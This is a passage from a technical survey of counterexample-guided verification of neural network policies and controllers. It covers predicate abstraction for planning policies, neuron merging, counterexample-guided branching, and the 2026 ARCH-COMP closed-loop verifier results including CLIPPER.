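| Transport, 32 neurons | 1 | 64 | 361 | 1,500 |
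| Transport, 64 neurons | 1 | 1.4 | 609 | 16 |

On the puzzle and Blocksworld failures, the fastest nuXmv method was 10 to 20 times as fast as witness splitting. On Transport, witness splitting was 11 to 190 times as fast as the fastest nuXmv method. All six failures occur within four actions, so bounded model checking needs few copies of the network to find them. A short simulation would also reveal any of them if it started in the right state, but the paper doesn't compare against random simulation.

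Witness splitting settled 20 policies, and concretization exclusion settled 17. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 policies, most of them easy, but it took 27,314 seconds on a six-block policy that considers cost, while witness splitting took 2,413.

The search order made a bigger difference than the choice of repair. The tool first explores the abstract states that differ from the unsafe condition in the fewest predicates. Without this rule, witness splitting settled 13 policies instead of 20, and the time to find the Blocksworld failure rose from 169 seconds to about eight hours. Reusing arrows from earlier rounds usually helped too, but much less.

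In the successful proofs, most refinements dealt with the rules rather than the network's choices. For the largest puzzle network that the tool proved safe, the loop ran for 66 rounds and collected 128 predicates, but only 12 of those rounds dealt with the network's choices. For the 32-neuron Transport network, by contrast, 20 of the 22 rounds did, probably because the loop had to try many start states before it found one that actually failed.

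A run stops when the network chooses an impossible action, so a policy can be safe simply because it gets stuck. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) restricted the same networks to actions that are possible in the current state. All six 8-puzzle policies then turned out to be unsafe, including the two that the 2023 loop had proved safe. The Blocksworld and Transport results that could be compared did not change. The restriction makes each query harder. A simple encoding settled only seven of the 27 policies, and an optimised one settled 18.

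### Choosing fewer predicates

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which its two states differ, even if the variable has no influence on the network's decision. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to avoid these irrelevant predicates. The method starts at the witness and moves variables towards their values in the other state. If the solver proves that moving a variable can't change the network's choice, the method adds no predicate for it.

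In the truck example, the witness is (2, 5) and the other state is (4, 2). The network still drives when d rises from 2 to 4 and f stays at 5, so if the method tests d first, it adds only f < 5. Each variable moves by the same fraction of the gap between the two states, and a binary search finds the smallest fraction at which some variable starts to affect the network's decision.

The researchers compared seven ways of choosing predicates on 18 policies, with ten random seeds for each. The new method added fewer predicates per disagreement, but the loop needed more rounds and ended with about as many in total. For the largest puzzle network, the average number of rounds rose from 58 to 83, while the number of predicates hardly changed (116 and 114).

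No method was consistently the fastest. On nine policies, choosing variables and split points at random took about as long as the best method. The results also varied widely between seeds, probably because the solver returned different witnesses. With some seeds but not others, the original repair was enough to prove the safety of an eight-block policy that the first 2023 experiment had left undecided.

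The position of the cut mattered somewhat more, and cutting at the witness's value usually worked better than cutting halfway between the two states. A midpoint cut removes more states when the guess is good, but the solver has confirmed the network's choice only at the witness.

### When actions can fail at random

The 2023 loop ignores how likely an outcome is, so a policy counts as unsafe even if it fails only once in a million runs. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit in the worst case, over all start states and any choices that the rules leave open.

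A counterexample is now usually a set of paths. Suppose the limit on failure probability is 0.2, and two abstract paths lead to failure with probabilities 0.15 and 0.1. Their total of 0.25 exceeds the limit. But if no start state allows both paths, they contribute at most 0.15 to the failure probability from any one start state. The counterexample is then spurious even though both paths are real.

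The extended loop first checks each path against the rules, then checks whether one start state allows enough of them to exceed the limit. It uses the network only after these two steps, to check whether the policy follows each path and whether it follows all of them from a common start state. If there is no common start state, the loop adds predicates that separate the start states it found for each path. The final check can miss a real failure, but the loop still ends with a correct answer, again because the number of states is finite.

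The tool can also calculate lower and upper bounds on the failure probability by changing the limit as it runs. The experiments used versions of the earlier benchmarks in which chance can cause failures, such as blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, so the results don't contradict the earlier safety proofs. Given 12 hours per case, the tool brought the bounds to within 0.05 of each other in 16 of 32 cases. In ten of these, the failure probability was at least 0.95. The intervals for the other six ranged from 0.17–0.19 to 0.37–0.41.

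In five more cases, the tool ran out of time or memory after narrowing the interval to less than 0.3. In the remaining 11, it found a lower bound of 0.1 or 0.19 but could not bring the upper bound below 1. These bounds can be used to prove that a policy breaks a limit set below the lower bound, but not that it meets any limit.

One obstacle was the number of paths the tool had to collect. It exceeded 10,000 in eight cases, and six of those runs didn't finish. Five general model checkers for probabilistic systems did much worse. Only one solved anything, a six-block case that took 180 seconds. The new tool solved the same case in less than 80 seconds.

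### What continuous plants lose

With integer states, a verifier can sometimes avoid over-approximation. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) studies policies that sum scores from many decision trees instead of using a neural network. It computes the exact set of states each policy can reach and stores it as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that can represent very large sets. This method verified more policies than policy predicate abstraction did, and in less time. It relies on the simple thresholds inside decision trees, so it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

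*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applied policy predicate abstraction to a robot with real-valued state variables. The abstraction is still finite, because n predicates give at most 2^n groups of states, and its safety proofs are still sound. But the completeness argument above no longer applies, because there are infinitely many states to separate. For many continuous systems, no algorithm can decide safety in every case.

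This can happen with the truck if d and f can be any real numbers between 0 and 5 and the truck can start anywhere with f < d. However many predicates of the form d > 2.7 or f < 3.1 the loop adds, at least one group will straddle the line f = d. That group contains a start state where the truck waits and another state where it drives, so the loop never finishes. If f is at least 0.5 less than d in every start state, groups narrower than 0.25 in both directions are enough for a proof. A safety margin can thus help the loop finish, as the finite state space did before.

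Concretization exclusion loses even more of its effectiveness when states are real-valued instead of integer. It still removes only one state, but that state is no longer one of a limited number, and infinitely many others remain just as close to the boundary.

Physical plants also make it harder to propagate predicates backwards. The planning rules have linear updates, so the weakest precondition can be computed by simple substitution. If a differential equation governs the plant, the verifier usually has to over-approximate this precondition, so a round can end without progress, as with SYNERGY's frontier splits.

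## Using a spurious counterexample to choose which neurons to refine

Most refinements so far have divided the set of states. A verifier can instead leave the input set whole and approximate the network more precisely. This is most useful for networks with many inputs, such as those that process images, because dividing a set with hundreds of dimensions takes too many cells. But a network can have thousands of neurons, and refining most of them would do little to help the proof. A spurious counterexample helps narrow the choice, because the verifier can run the real network on the counterexample's input and find which neurons the approximation gets wrong.

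### Merging neurons and undoing a merge

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the CEGAR loop by shrinking the network. It merges neurons so that the output can only rise. If the specification sets an upper limit on the output and the merged network stays within it, the original network does too.

Merging neurons works only if they are in the same layer and affect the output in the same way. The method sorts neurons into four classes, according to whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether raising their values raises or lowers the output. If a neuron fits several classes, the method replaces it with up to four copies, each with only the outgoing connections that suit its class. The network's output stays the same, but the network can become four times as large before any merging starts.

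For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each input and the sum of the outgoing weights. Suppose a layer has three such neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 1, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), b = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), c = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

The output, a + b + c, has a maximum of 7, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The specification requires it to stay below 10. Merging all three neurons gives 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which reaches 12 at the same input. The real output there is 7, so the counterexample is spurious.

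To decide which neuron to separate again, the method runs both networks on the counterexample. It scores each original neuron by multiplying the difference between its value and the merged neuron's value by the largest change the merge made to any of its incoming weights.

| Neuron | Own value | Merged value | Largest weight change | Score | Highest output if separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
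| a | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| c | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The method separates a, which lowers the highest output to 9 and completes the proof with two neurons instead of three. Separating b would have worked better, because b's weights are the ones that inflate the merged neuron. But b scores 0 because the merge doesn't change b's own value. With a limit of 8.5, the method would have needed another round of refinement.

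Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to check the merged networks. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. On 90 problems specific to collision avoidance, with a 20-hour limit, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. On the problems solved both ways, the median time fell from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. In another 900 problems, the task was to determine whether small changes to the input could change the advice. Marabou solved 893 of these on its own but only 805 with merging, although merging was usually much faster when it worked.

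The researchers also tried using sample inputs to decide how far to merge. This version stopped merging as soon as a sample violated the specification in the merged network. It was almost always slower than merging as far as possible, down to at most four neurons per layer, and then undoing merges as needed. Starting from such small networks probably takes more rounds of refinement, but Marabou can check each network quickly.

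### Changing the limit along with the network

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) adds a step intended to avoid some spurious counterexamples. Its method, CEGARETTE, adjusts the specification to allow for the error that merging introduces.

In their example, a network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, so its output lies between 680 and 714. The limit is 800. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every input becomes a spurious counterexample. However, the merge has raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the verifier can raise the limit by the same amount, to 1,486. The merged network stays below this limit, which proves the original network safe without undoing the merge.

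In general, CEGARETTE computes a lower bound L on the merged network's output and an upper bound U on the original's. If L is greater than U, it raises the limit by L − U. The merged network's output is at least L, so it can stay within the raised limit only if U is within the original limit, in which case U alone proves the property, as the bound of 714 does in the example. Raising the limit may therefore lead the verifier to more useful counterexamples, but it can't yield a proof that U doesn't already provide. Bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs at the same input would avoid this problem.

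In tests on ACAS Xu and digit-recognition networks, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 problems, compared with 1,618 for the older merging method. Some of this gain may come from computing a bound on the original network, which the older method doesn't do. On ACAS Xu, CEGARETTE finished 851 problems and the older method 397, but the older method was faster on most of the problems that both finished. On the deepest digit-recognition network, the older method finished more problems, 595 against 529. Cohen and colleagues did not compare either method with Marabou without merging.

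### Narrowing the region where a failure could be

Other methods keep every neuron and tighten the relaxations instead. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, use the whole region where the relaxed network violates the specification, not just one point in it. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs:

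y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The specification requires y₂ to be greater than y₁. The second ReLU always has a positive input, so only the first is unstable. Its input, z = x₁ − x₂, lies between −2 and 2, so its upper line is 0.5z + 1. Substituting this line for y₁ gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

This bound falls to −0.5 when both inputs are −1, so the check is inconclusive. The true minimum of y₂ − y₁ is 0.5.

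The bound is zero or negative only in a small triangle in one corner of the input square, so a real violation could occur only there. Within this triangle, z lies between −1/3 and 1. The upper line for this narrower range is 0.75z + 0.25, which raises the lower bound on y₂ − y₁ to 0.25. The triangle therefore contains no violation, and the proof is complete.

The method finds the narrower ranges by solving two linear programs for each input and each unstable neuron, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. This is slow on large networks, and linear-programming solvers usually can't benefit from the graphics processors that make modern verifiers fast.

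### Scoring neurons at the counterexample

In branch and bound, splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error but adds another case to check, so a poor choice of neuron can waste a great deal of work. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, introduce DRG-BaB, which uses a spurious counterexample to make this choice. It handles each case as follows:

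1. Use CROWN to compute a linear lower bound, w·x + b, on the network's margin. The network violates the specification if its margin is zero or negative.
2. Find the input x* that minimises this bound. For each input variable, this is the lower end of its range if its weight in w is zero or positive, and the upper end if the weight is negative.
3. If the bound is positive at x*, the case is safe. Otherwise, run the real network on x*. If the network violates the specification there, the failure is confirmed.
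4. If x* is spurious, score every unstable neuron. Split the one with the highest score and add both new cases to the list.

Step 2 takes almost no time because the verifier has already computed w. The score is based on what Li, Song and Li call the directional relaxation gap:

score = |A| · [u(z* − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) − ReLU(z*)] if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here z* is the neuron's input when the network runs on x*, and ℓ and u are the bounds on that input. The expression in square brackets is how far the upper line is above the true ReLU output at z*. The coefficient A is how much the margin's bound changes when the neuron's output rises by 1.

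If A is negative, a higher output lowers the margin, so the bound uses the neuron's upper line. Any excess height in that line makes the relaxed network look less safe than the real one. If A is positive, the bound uses the lower line, αz, and the verifier can already reduce the error by adjusting the slope α. It can't adjust the upper line, which is determined by the bounds ℓ and u, so the score counts only the upper line's error.

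The previous example has one unstable neuron, with A = −1. The bound is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z* = 0. The upper line has a height of 1 there and the true output is 0, so the score is 1. The real margin is 0.5 and the bound is −0.5, so this neuron accounts for the whole error. Splitting it at z = 0 gives two cases:

- If z ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5.
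- If z ≥ 0, then y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5.

One split therefore completes the proof.

When there are several neurons, the one with the highest score may not be the one with the widest input range. Suppose one neuron's input lies between −2 and 18, another's lies between −4 and 4, and both have A = −1. A rule based on width would split the first. But if their inputs at x* are 8 and 0, the first neuron's upper line is too high by 1 and the second's by 2, so DRG-BaB splits the second.

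Comparing the greatest possible excess of each neuron, 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, is simpler and would lead to the same choice without a counterexample. The counterexample matters when a neuron's excess at x* is well below its maximum. For example, a neuron with inputs between −6 and 6 can have an excess of up to 3, but its excess is only 0.5 if its input at x* is 5.

### How much the counterexample helps

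Li, Song and Li built their score into alpha-beta-CROWN and compared it with two established rules. BaBSR, which is based on sensitivity, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help, without testing any. FSB takes the most promising neurons from BaBSR, tries splitting each one, and recomputes the bounds to see which split helps most. The tests checked whether small changes to an image could change how a network classifies it. The table gives averages, with CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) in the first three rows and MNIST (handwritten digits) in the last.

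| Network | BaBSR branches | DRG branches | FSB branches | BaBSR time | DRG time | FSB time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 s | 7.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 s | 30.9 s | 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 s | 29.4 s | 26.1 s |
| ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 s | 9.6 s | 8.4 s |

The large reduction on the Deep network comes from a few hard problems, since the median number of branches was one with BaBSR and zero with DRG-BaB. At least half of the problems therefore needed hardly any splitting. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, but a few very difficult ones made its average time worse. The two methods timed out about equally often overall. FSB had the fewest branches on all four networks and the shortest average time on three.

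Measuring the excess at the centre of the input set instead of at x* increased the average number of branches from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. The counterexample therefore helps, but on the Deep network most of the improvement over BaBSR remains without it.

Other parts of the score mattered more. Replacing A with the real network's gradient at x* raised the average on the Deep network to more than 300,000 branches. The real gradient is zero for any neuron that is inactive at x*, even if its relaxation contributes to the false violation. Counting the lower line's error as well raised the average from 578 branches to 43,855 on the Base problems that both versions solved.

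*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead than FSB. It tests two levels of splits during the first few rounds, when a bad choice does the most damage, and then returns to a faster rule. In alpha-beta-CROWN, this cut the average time by roughly 15% to 24% compared with FSB on problems that needed splitting, but it solved only two more problems (619 instead of 617 out of 1,072). The gain was larger in Marabou, where it solved 47 problems instead of 30 on one set of benchmarks.

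Both FSB and the lookahead method in alpha-beta-CROWN use BaBSR to choose which splits to test. A verifier could instead use the DRG score to shortlist a few neurons based on the counterexample, then choose between them with trial splits. Neither paper tests this combination.

### When the network runs at every time step

All these experiments evaluate a network once per input. In a closed loop, a verifier that links the steps needs a copy of the network for every control decision, as in bounded model checking. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that verifiers can cover more of the state space when the controller runs less often.

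Splitting a neuron at one step fixes the sign of its input only at that step. In the earlier example, x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5·ReLU(x_t), splitting at the first step is enough because the state never changes sign afterwards. If a controller overshoots and corrects itself, the signs may change from step to step. A neuron that is unstable at ten steps could then require up to 2^10 = 1,024 cases.

The DRG score could in principle be extended to a closed loop. If the verifier keeps its bounds in terms of the starting state, then x* is a starting state. The verifier can simulate the real system from x* and measure the excess at every copy of every neuron along the trajectory. The coefficient A would include the plant's effect on later steps. Suppose the plant doubles any deviation at each step. An error of 0.01 after the first step grows to 5.12 by the tenth, so a neuron that introduces the same error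 at both steps could score 512 times as high at the first.

Choosing neurons from a spurious counterexample doesn't work as well if the verifier reduces the reachable set to a box after every step. The counterexample is then a point in the latest box, which the real system may be unable to reach. If so, the relevant error may have come from earlier steps, and splitting a neuron at the current step could be wasted work. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce this error by combining several control steps into one large network. Each additional step makes the verification problem harder, and Akinwande and colleagues report that three steps was the limit for this method.

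Merging neurons is also harder to use in a control loop. A merged network gives only an upper bound on the command, but computing the plant's next states requires a lower bound too, so the verifier would need a second merged network. If it then let the command take any value between the two bounds, it would lose some information about how the command depends on the state.

The plant's nonlinear terms add errors that splitting neurons can't remove. Akinwande and colleagues' verifier can refine either the plant or the network, and on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks it never split a neuron. On a car model with a 500-neuron controller, the first pass found only seven unstable neurons, and most of the error that affected the result came from the plant. The DRG score doesn't cover plant errors, but a verifier could calculate a similar score for each nonlinear term from that term's excess at the counterexample.

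Li, Song and Li chose to test image classifiers rather than controllers with few inputs, because splitting the input set works well for such controllers. The ARCH-COMP controllers that Akinwande and colleagues tested belong to systems with two to 12 state variables. Choosing neurons carefully is more likely to help with controllers that read camera images, because their networks are much larger and splitting the input set is impractical.

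## How closed-loop verifiers of 2026 use failing simulations

Researchers have mostly tested counterexample-guided neuron choice on single networks. Tools that verify whole control loops use counterexamples more simply. They search for a failing trajectory and stop if they find one. The four tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) differ in how they search and how carefully they check a failure.

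### Searching for a failure before attempting a proof

Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's workflow, which runs automatically on most of the benchmarks:

1. Simulate the system from random starting states.
2. If a run violates the specification, compute a reachable set along that run, and report a failure if the set confirms the violation.
3. If no run violates the specification, compute the reachable set for the whole starting set and try to prove the specification.

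Simulating first makes sense because a few runs usually take much less time than a proof attempt. In the *CORA Manual*, Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues list settings for the number of runs and the share that start at corners of the starting set, where extreme behaviour is often easiest to find.

JuliaReach computes a reachable set from a single starting point that the user picks. CROWN-Reach combines a falsifier, which simulates from sampled starting states, with branch and bound over the starting set. It bounds the controller with CROWN and the plant with Taylor models, which represent a set as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error.

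### Why a failing simulation is not yet a proof

CORA's simulator uses ode45, a standard MATLAB solver for differential equations. Such solvers move forward in small steps and estimate their error, but they don't guarantee a limit on it.

Suppose a state starts at x = 1 and follows ẋ = −x, and the specification requires it to stay at or above 0.35 for one second. The exact value after one second is e^(−1), or about 0.368, so the system is safe. Forward Euler, the simplest numerical method, multiplies x by 0.9 in each 0.1-second step and ends at 0.349, which looks like a failure. The ode45 solver is far more accurate, but it can also produce a false failure when the margin is small enough.

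A validated simulation, like those in C2E2, encloses the exact trajectory instead. In this example, the exact factor for each step is e^(−0.1), which Taylor's theorem places between 0.9045 and 0.905. After ten steps, the state must therefore lie between 0.3665 and 0.3686. There are three possible outcomes, depending on the limit in the specification:

- With a limit of 0.35, the whole interval is above the limit, so the Euler result was a false alarm.
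- With a limit of 0.37, the whole interval is below the limit, which confirms the failure.
- With a limit of 0.367, the interval straddles the limit, so the tool needs smaller steps or a more accurate formula.

CORA and JuliaReach do this with the same reachability code they use for proofs. The reachable set starts as a single point or a very small region, so it usually stays thin and takes little time to compute.

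The competition report describes no such check for CROWN-Reach, but this doesn't cast doubt on the seven failures CROWN-Reach reported in 2026. CORA and JuliaReach confirmed two of them with validated runs. The other five are in an aircraft benchmark that uses one-second time steps, so there is no differential equation to solve.

### Which specifications the tools settled

The table gives the results of the three tools that used the benchmarks' sampled controllers, with times in seconds. It leaves out the aircraft benchmark.

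| Specification | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proof, 3.2 | Proof, 2.9 | Proof, 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box | Proof, 9.0 | Proof, 2.9 | Proof, 66 |
| Same cart, reach a goal (tanh) | Proof, 2.4 | Proof, 5.9 | Proof, 0.1 |
| Same cart, reach a goal (sigmoid) | Proof, 4.7 | Proof, 7.1 | Proof, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | Proof, 8.0 | Proof, 10.5 | Proof, 7.1 |
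| Single pendulum | Proof, 4.1 | Proof, 0.6 | Proof, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Proof, 67 | Proof, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | Failure, 5.6 | Failure, 1.2 | Failure, 0.4 |
| Airplane | Failure, 6.8 | Failure, 6.1 | Failure, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | Proof, 5.2 | Proof, 3.2 | Proof, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Proof, 33 | Proof, 3,466 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown |
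| Navigation, standard controller | Proof, 412 | Proof, 135 | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | Proof, 2.3 | Proof, 22 | Proof, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | Smaller set only, 227 | Unknown | – |

(The more robust double-pendulum controller fails because it has to meet stricter limits than the less robust one. CROWN-Reach's cart-pole entry appears in the report under the name "Balancing".)

In the aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, a plane descends towards another about 130 feet below it. Every second, a neural network advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. The planes must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can usually choose between several accelerations, but the tools tested only two fixed strategies: always choosing the middle one, or always choosing the one that brings the planes closer.

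With the middle option, all three tools proved the planes safe at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found failures at 25.5 and 28.5. With the other strategy, which JuliaReach did not test, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety only at 19.5. The proof and the failure at 22.5 are both correct, but the full benchmark is unsafe at that rate because one failing sequence of choices is enough to make it so. At 19.5 the full benchmark is still unsettled, because a pilot could mix the options and a proof for one strategy doesn't cover the others.

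If we count each aircraft case separately, there are 23 specifications. Tools proved 14 of them for the full starting set and found failures in another seven, leaving the docking and cart-pole problems open. CORA proved the cart-pole specification only after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The cart-pole controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each one can add to the error. The organisers attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its specification, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

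Whenever one of these three tools found a failure, every other tool that tried the same specification also found one. All the unknown results are on specifications that another tool proved or that remain open. On this suite, then, the tools have more trouble completing proofs than finding failures.

The known failures may be easy to find, however. JuliaReach found both the airplane and double-pendulum failures by starting with every variable at its highest permitted value. The airplane failed within seven control decisions and the pendulum within 18. CROWN-Reach's failing run for the pendulum starts from the same corner of the starting set. The suite doesn't test whether these tools can find failures that start from a thin strip inside that set.

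immrax, with its continuous version of the controllers, attempted six specifications and proved four. The single-pendulum failure it found also starts from the upper corner. Its result for attitude control is unclear, because the results table marks the specification as violated while the text describes a proof. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already listed attitude control as one of two benchmarks where immrax's results differed from those of the other tools.

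### Grids chosen in advance

When a proof required splitting the starting set, most of the tools used a grid fixed in advance for that benchmark. CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 equal cells for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation problem. JuliaReach used 240 cells for the cart that must stay in a box. For the unicycle, it used 21, dividing the heading into seven parts and one position coordinate into three, and leaving the other position coordinate and the speed whole. immrax used an even grid of 225 cells for the robust navigation controller.

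The report mentions splitting in CORA only for the standard navigation controller, where CORA splits recursively. CORA's proof for the quadrotor took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, using 1,024 cells, took about 100 times as long. CORA represents sets with polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries and track how variables depend on each other, and this better description of the set can evidently avoid a lot of splitting.

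A tool can be far from a proof when its reachable sets are too loose. JuliaReach succeeded on the quadrotor only after shrinking all six uncertain coordinates to 1% of their range, which leaves a trillionth of the starting set's volume. Covering the whole set would take a trillion cells of that size, which is infeasible, although cells that small may not be necessary everywhere.

### Bounding the plant and the network together

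CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, chooses its splits during verification. It represents the system's whole run as one graph, with a copy of the plant and the controller for every time step, and computes linear bounds through the whole graph. CROWN can already bound the neurons, so CLIPPER mainly adds a way to bound the plant's nonlinear terms.

CLIPPER first places a grid over the range of each nonlinear function and stores an upper and a lower value at every grid point. Suppose the function is x² for x between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. Straight lines joining the values 0, 1 and 4 lie on or above the curve, and the same lines lowered by 0.25 lie on or below it.

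Bound propagation needs a single line on each side, so CLIPPER picks a slope and shifts each line until it clears all the grid values. With a slope of 2, this gives

2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x.

The two lines are 1.25 apart. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1, it can use a slope of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, which reduces the distance between the lines to 0.25 in each half. Any slope gives a sound bound because CLIPPER calculates the shift afterwards, so it can adjust the slopes freely to tighten the final bound.

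The same method works for functions of several variables, such as the unicycle's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER bounds this product as a whole. In one test, bounding the parts separately and combining them produced a set about 3.3 times smaller by volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

CLIPPER then runs branch and bound, computing each bound through the plant and network together. If the bounds for a subproblem don't prove the specification, CLIPPER looks for a counterexample among the subproblem's starting states and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it scores every available split and makes the highest-scoring one. The pseudocode doesn't specify how to search for the counterexample.

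### Splitting a state in the middle of a run

CLIPPER can split a neuron, the starting set or the state at any later step. For example, it can separate trajectories whose position at step 15 is at most 2 from those whose position is at least 2. Every trajectory belongs to at least one of these groups, so proving a property for both groups proves it for all trajectories.

Splitting at a later step can help when splitting the starting set does little. A small disturbance affects the unicycle's speed at every step, so even trajectories from the same starting state spread apart. Splitting the starting set can't reduce this spread, but splitting the possible states at step 15 narrows the range that all later bounds have to cover.

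When CLIPPER splits at a later step, the cut should fall on a grid line of the plant's bounds. If it doesn't, CLIPPER extends both halves to the nearest grid lines, so they overlap and it does some work twice. In either case, it has to recompute the bounds for the steps after the split separately for each half.

More seriously, the set at step 15 may contain unreachable states, which can also lead the verifier to choose the wrong neurons. If the system would fail from one of those states, no number of splits at step 15 can complete the proof, so the verifier has to tighten the bounds at an earlier step.

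To measure the benefit of later splits, Akinwande and colleagues ran two versions of CLIPPER until each had 96 pieces. One could split only at the start, and the other at any step.

| Benchmark | Start only, volume | Any step, volume | Start only, time | Any step, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 86 s | 108 s |
| Attitude control | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s | 2,619 s |

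Splitting at any step, rather than only at the start, made the final sets 1.4 times smaller by volume for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for the attitude problem. Because these problems have four and six state variables, each side was only about 8% shorter on average. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Both versions were limited to the same number of pieces. If they had been given equal time instead, the version that splits only at the start could have made more splits, so its disadvantage might have been smaller.

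### What "solved" means in CLIPPER's results

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 specifications from the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks as the 2026 one. They converted the plants to discrete time with forward Euler. Eight of the specifications hold for the discrete-time plants and four do not. They report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, but this total combines two kinds of result.

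| Tool | True specifications proved (of 8) | Sets computed for false ones (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 |

On the four false specifications, a tool counted as successful if it computed the reachable sets. The researchers checked that these specifications are false with a separate sampler, which was the same for every tool. They switched off CROWN-Reach's falsifier and bypassed the function in CORA that simulates first, because finding a failure early would have ended the run before there was a set to measure. The experiment therefore compares how well the tools compute sets and doesn't test how well CLIPPER finds failures.

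CLIPPER proved one more of the true specifications than CORA. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60, but CORA was 3 to 14 times as fast on the unicycle and navigation problems. CLIPPER encloses each reachable set in an axis-aligned box, which takes in extra, unreachable states when the vehicle turns (the wrapping effect). OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which translate the plant and network into an optimisation problem with binary variables, could handle only four of the 12 specifications, and CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times as fast on those four.

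CROWN-Reach's single proof is weak evidence about its usual performance, because the tool normally works in continuous time and Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code for the comparison.

The conversion to discrete time also changed some of the answers. In continuous time, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved three of the four specifications that are false in discrete time (the single pendulum and the two in which the cart must reach a goal). The fourth, the airplane, fails in both versions. The cart is attached to a spring and swings back and forth without friction. Forward Euler with half-second steps enlarges such a swing by about 12% per step, or threefold over the ten steps, which is probably why the discrete cart misses its goal.

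The Euler formula defines the discrete model's motion but only approximates the continuous system's, so these failures are real for the discrete model and not for the continuous system.

### Braking for an obstacle seen by a camera

Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on the braking problem that Cai, Fan and Bak studied, in which a network takes an image of the road as input and must stop the car before it hits an obstacle. Cai and colleagues divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations in each. They set aside the cells with failures and tried to prove the rest safe. In the hardest version, 3,868 cells remained inconclusive.

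Here, each simulated failure removed a cell from those left to prove safe, and the result was a map of safe and unsafe starting states.

CLIPPER's experiment proved 1,116 of the inconclusive cells safe and left 2,752 open. A simple physical argument accounts for 1,105 of these proofs. The network can't make the car accelerate, and drag slows it at every step, so if the car would stop in time without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does. Bounding the network and plant proved at most 11 more cells safe.

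### How a failing trajectory affects the next split

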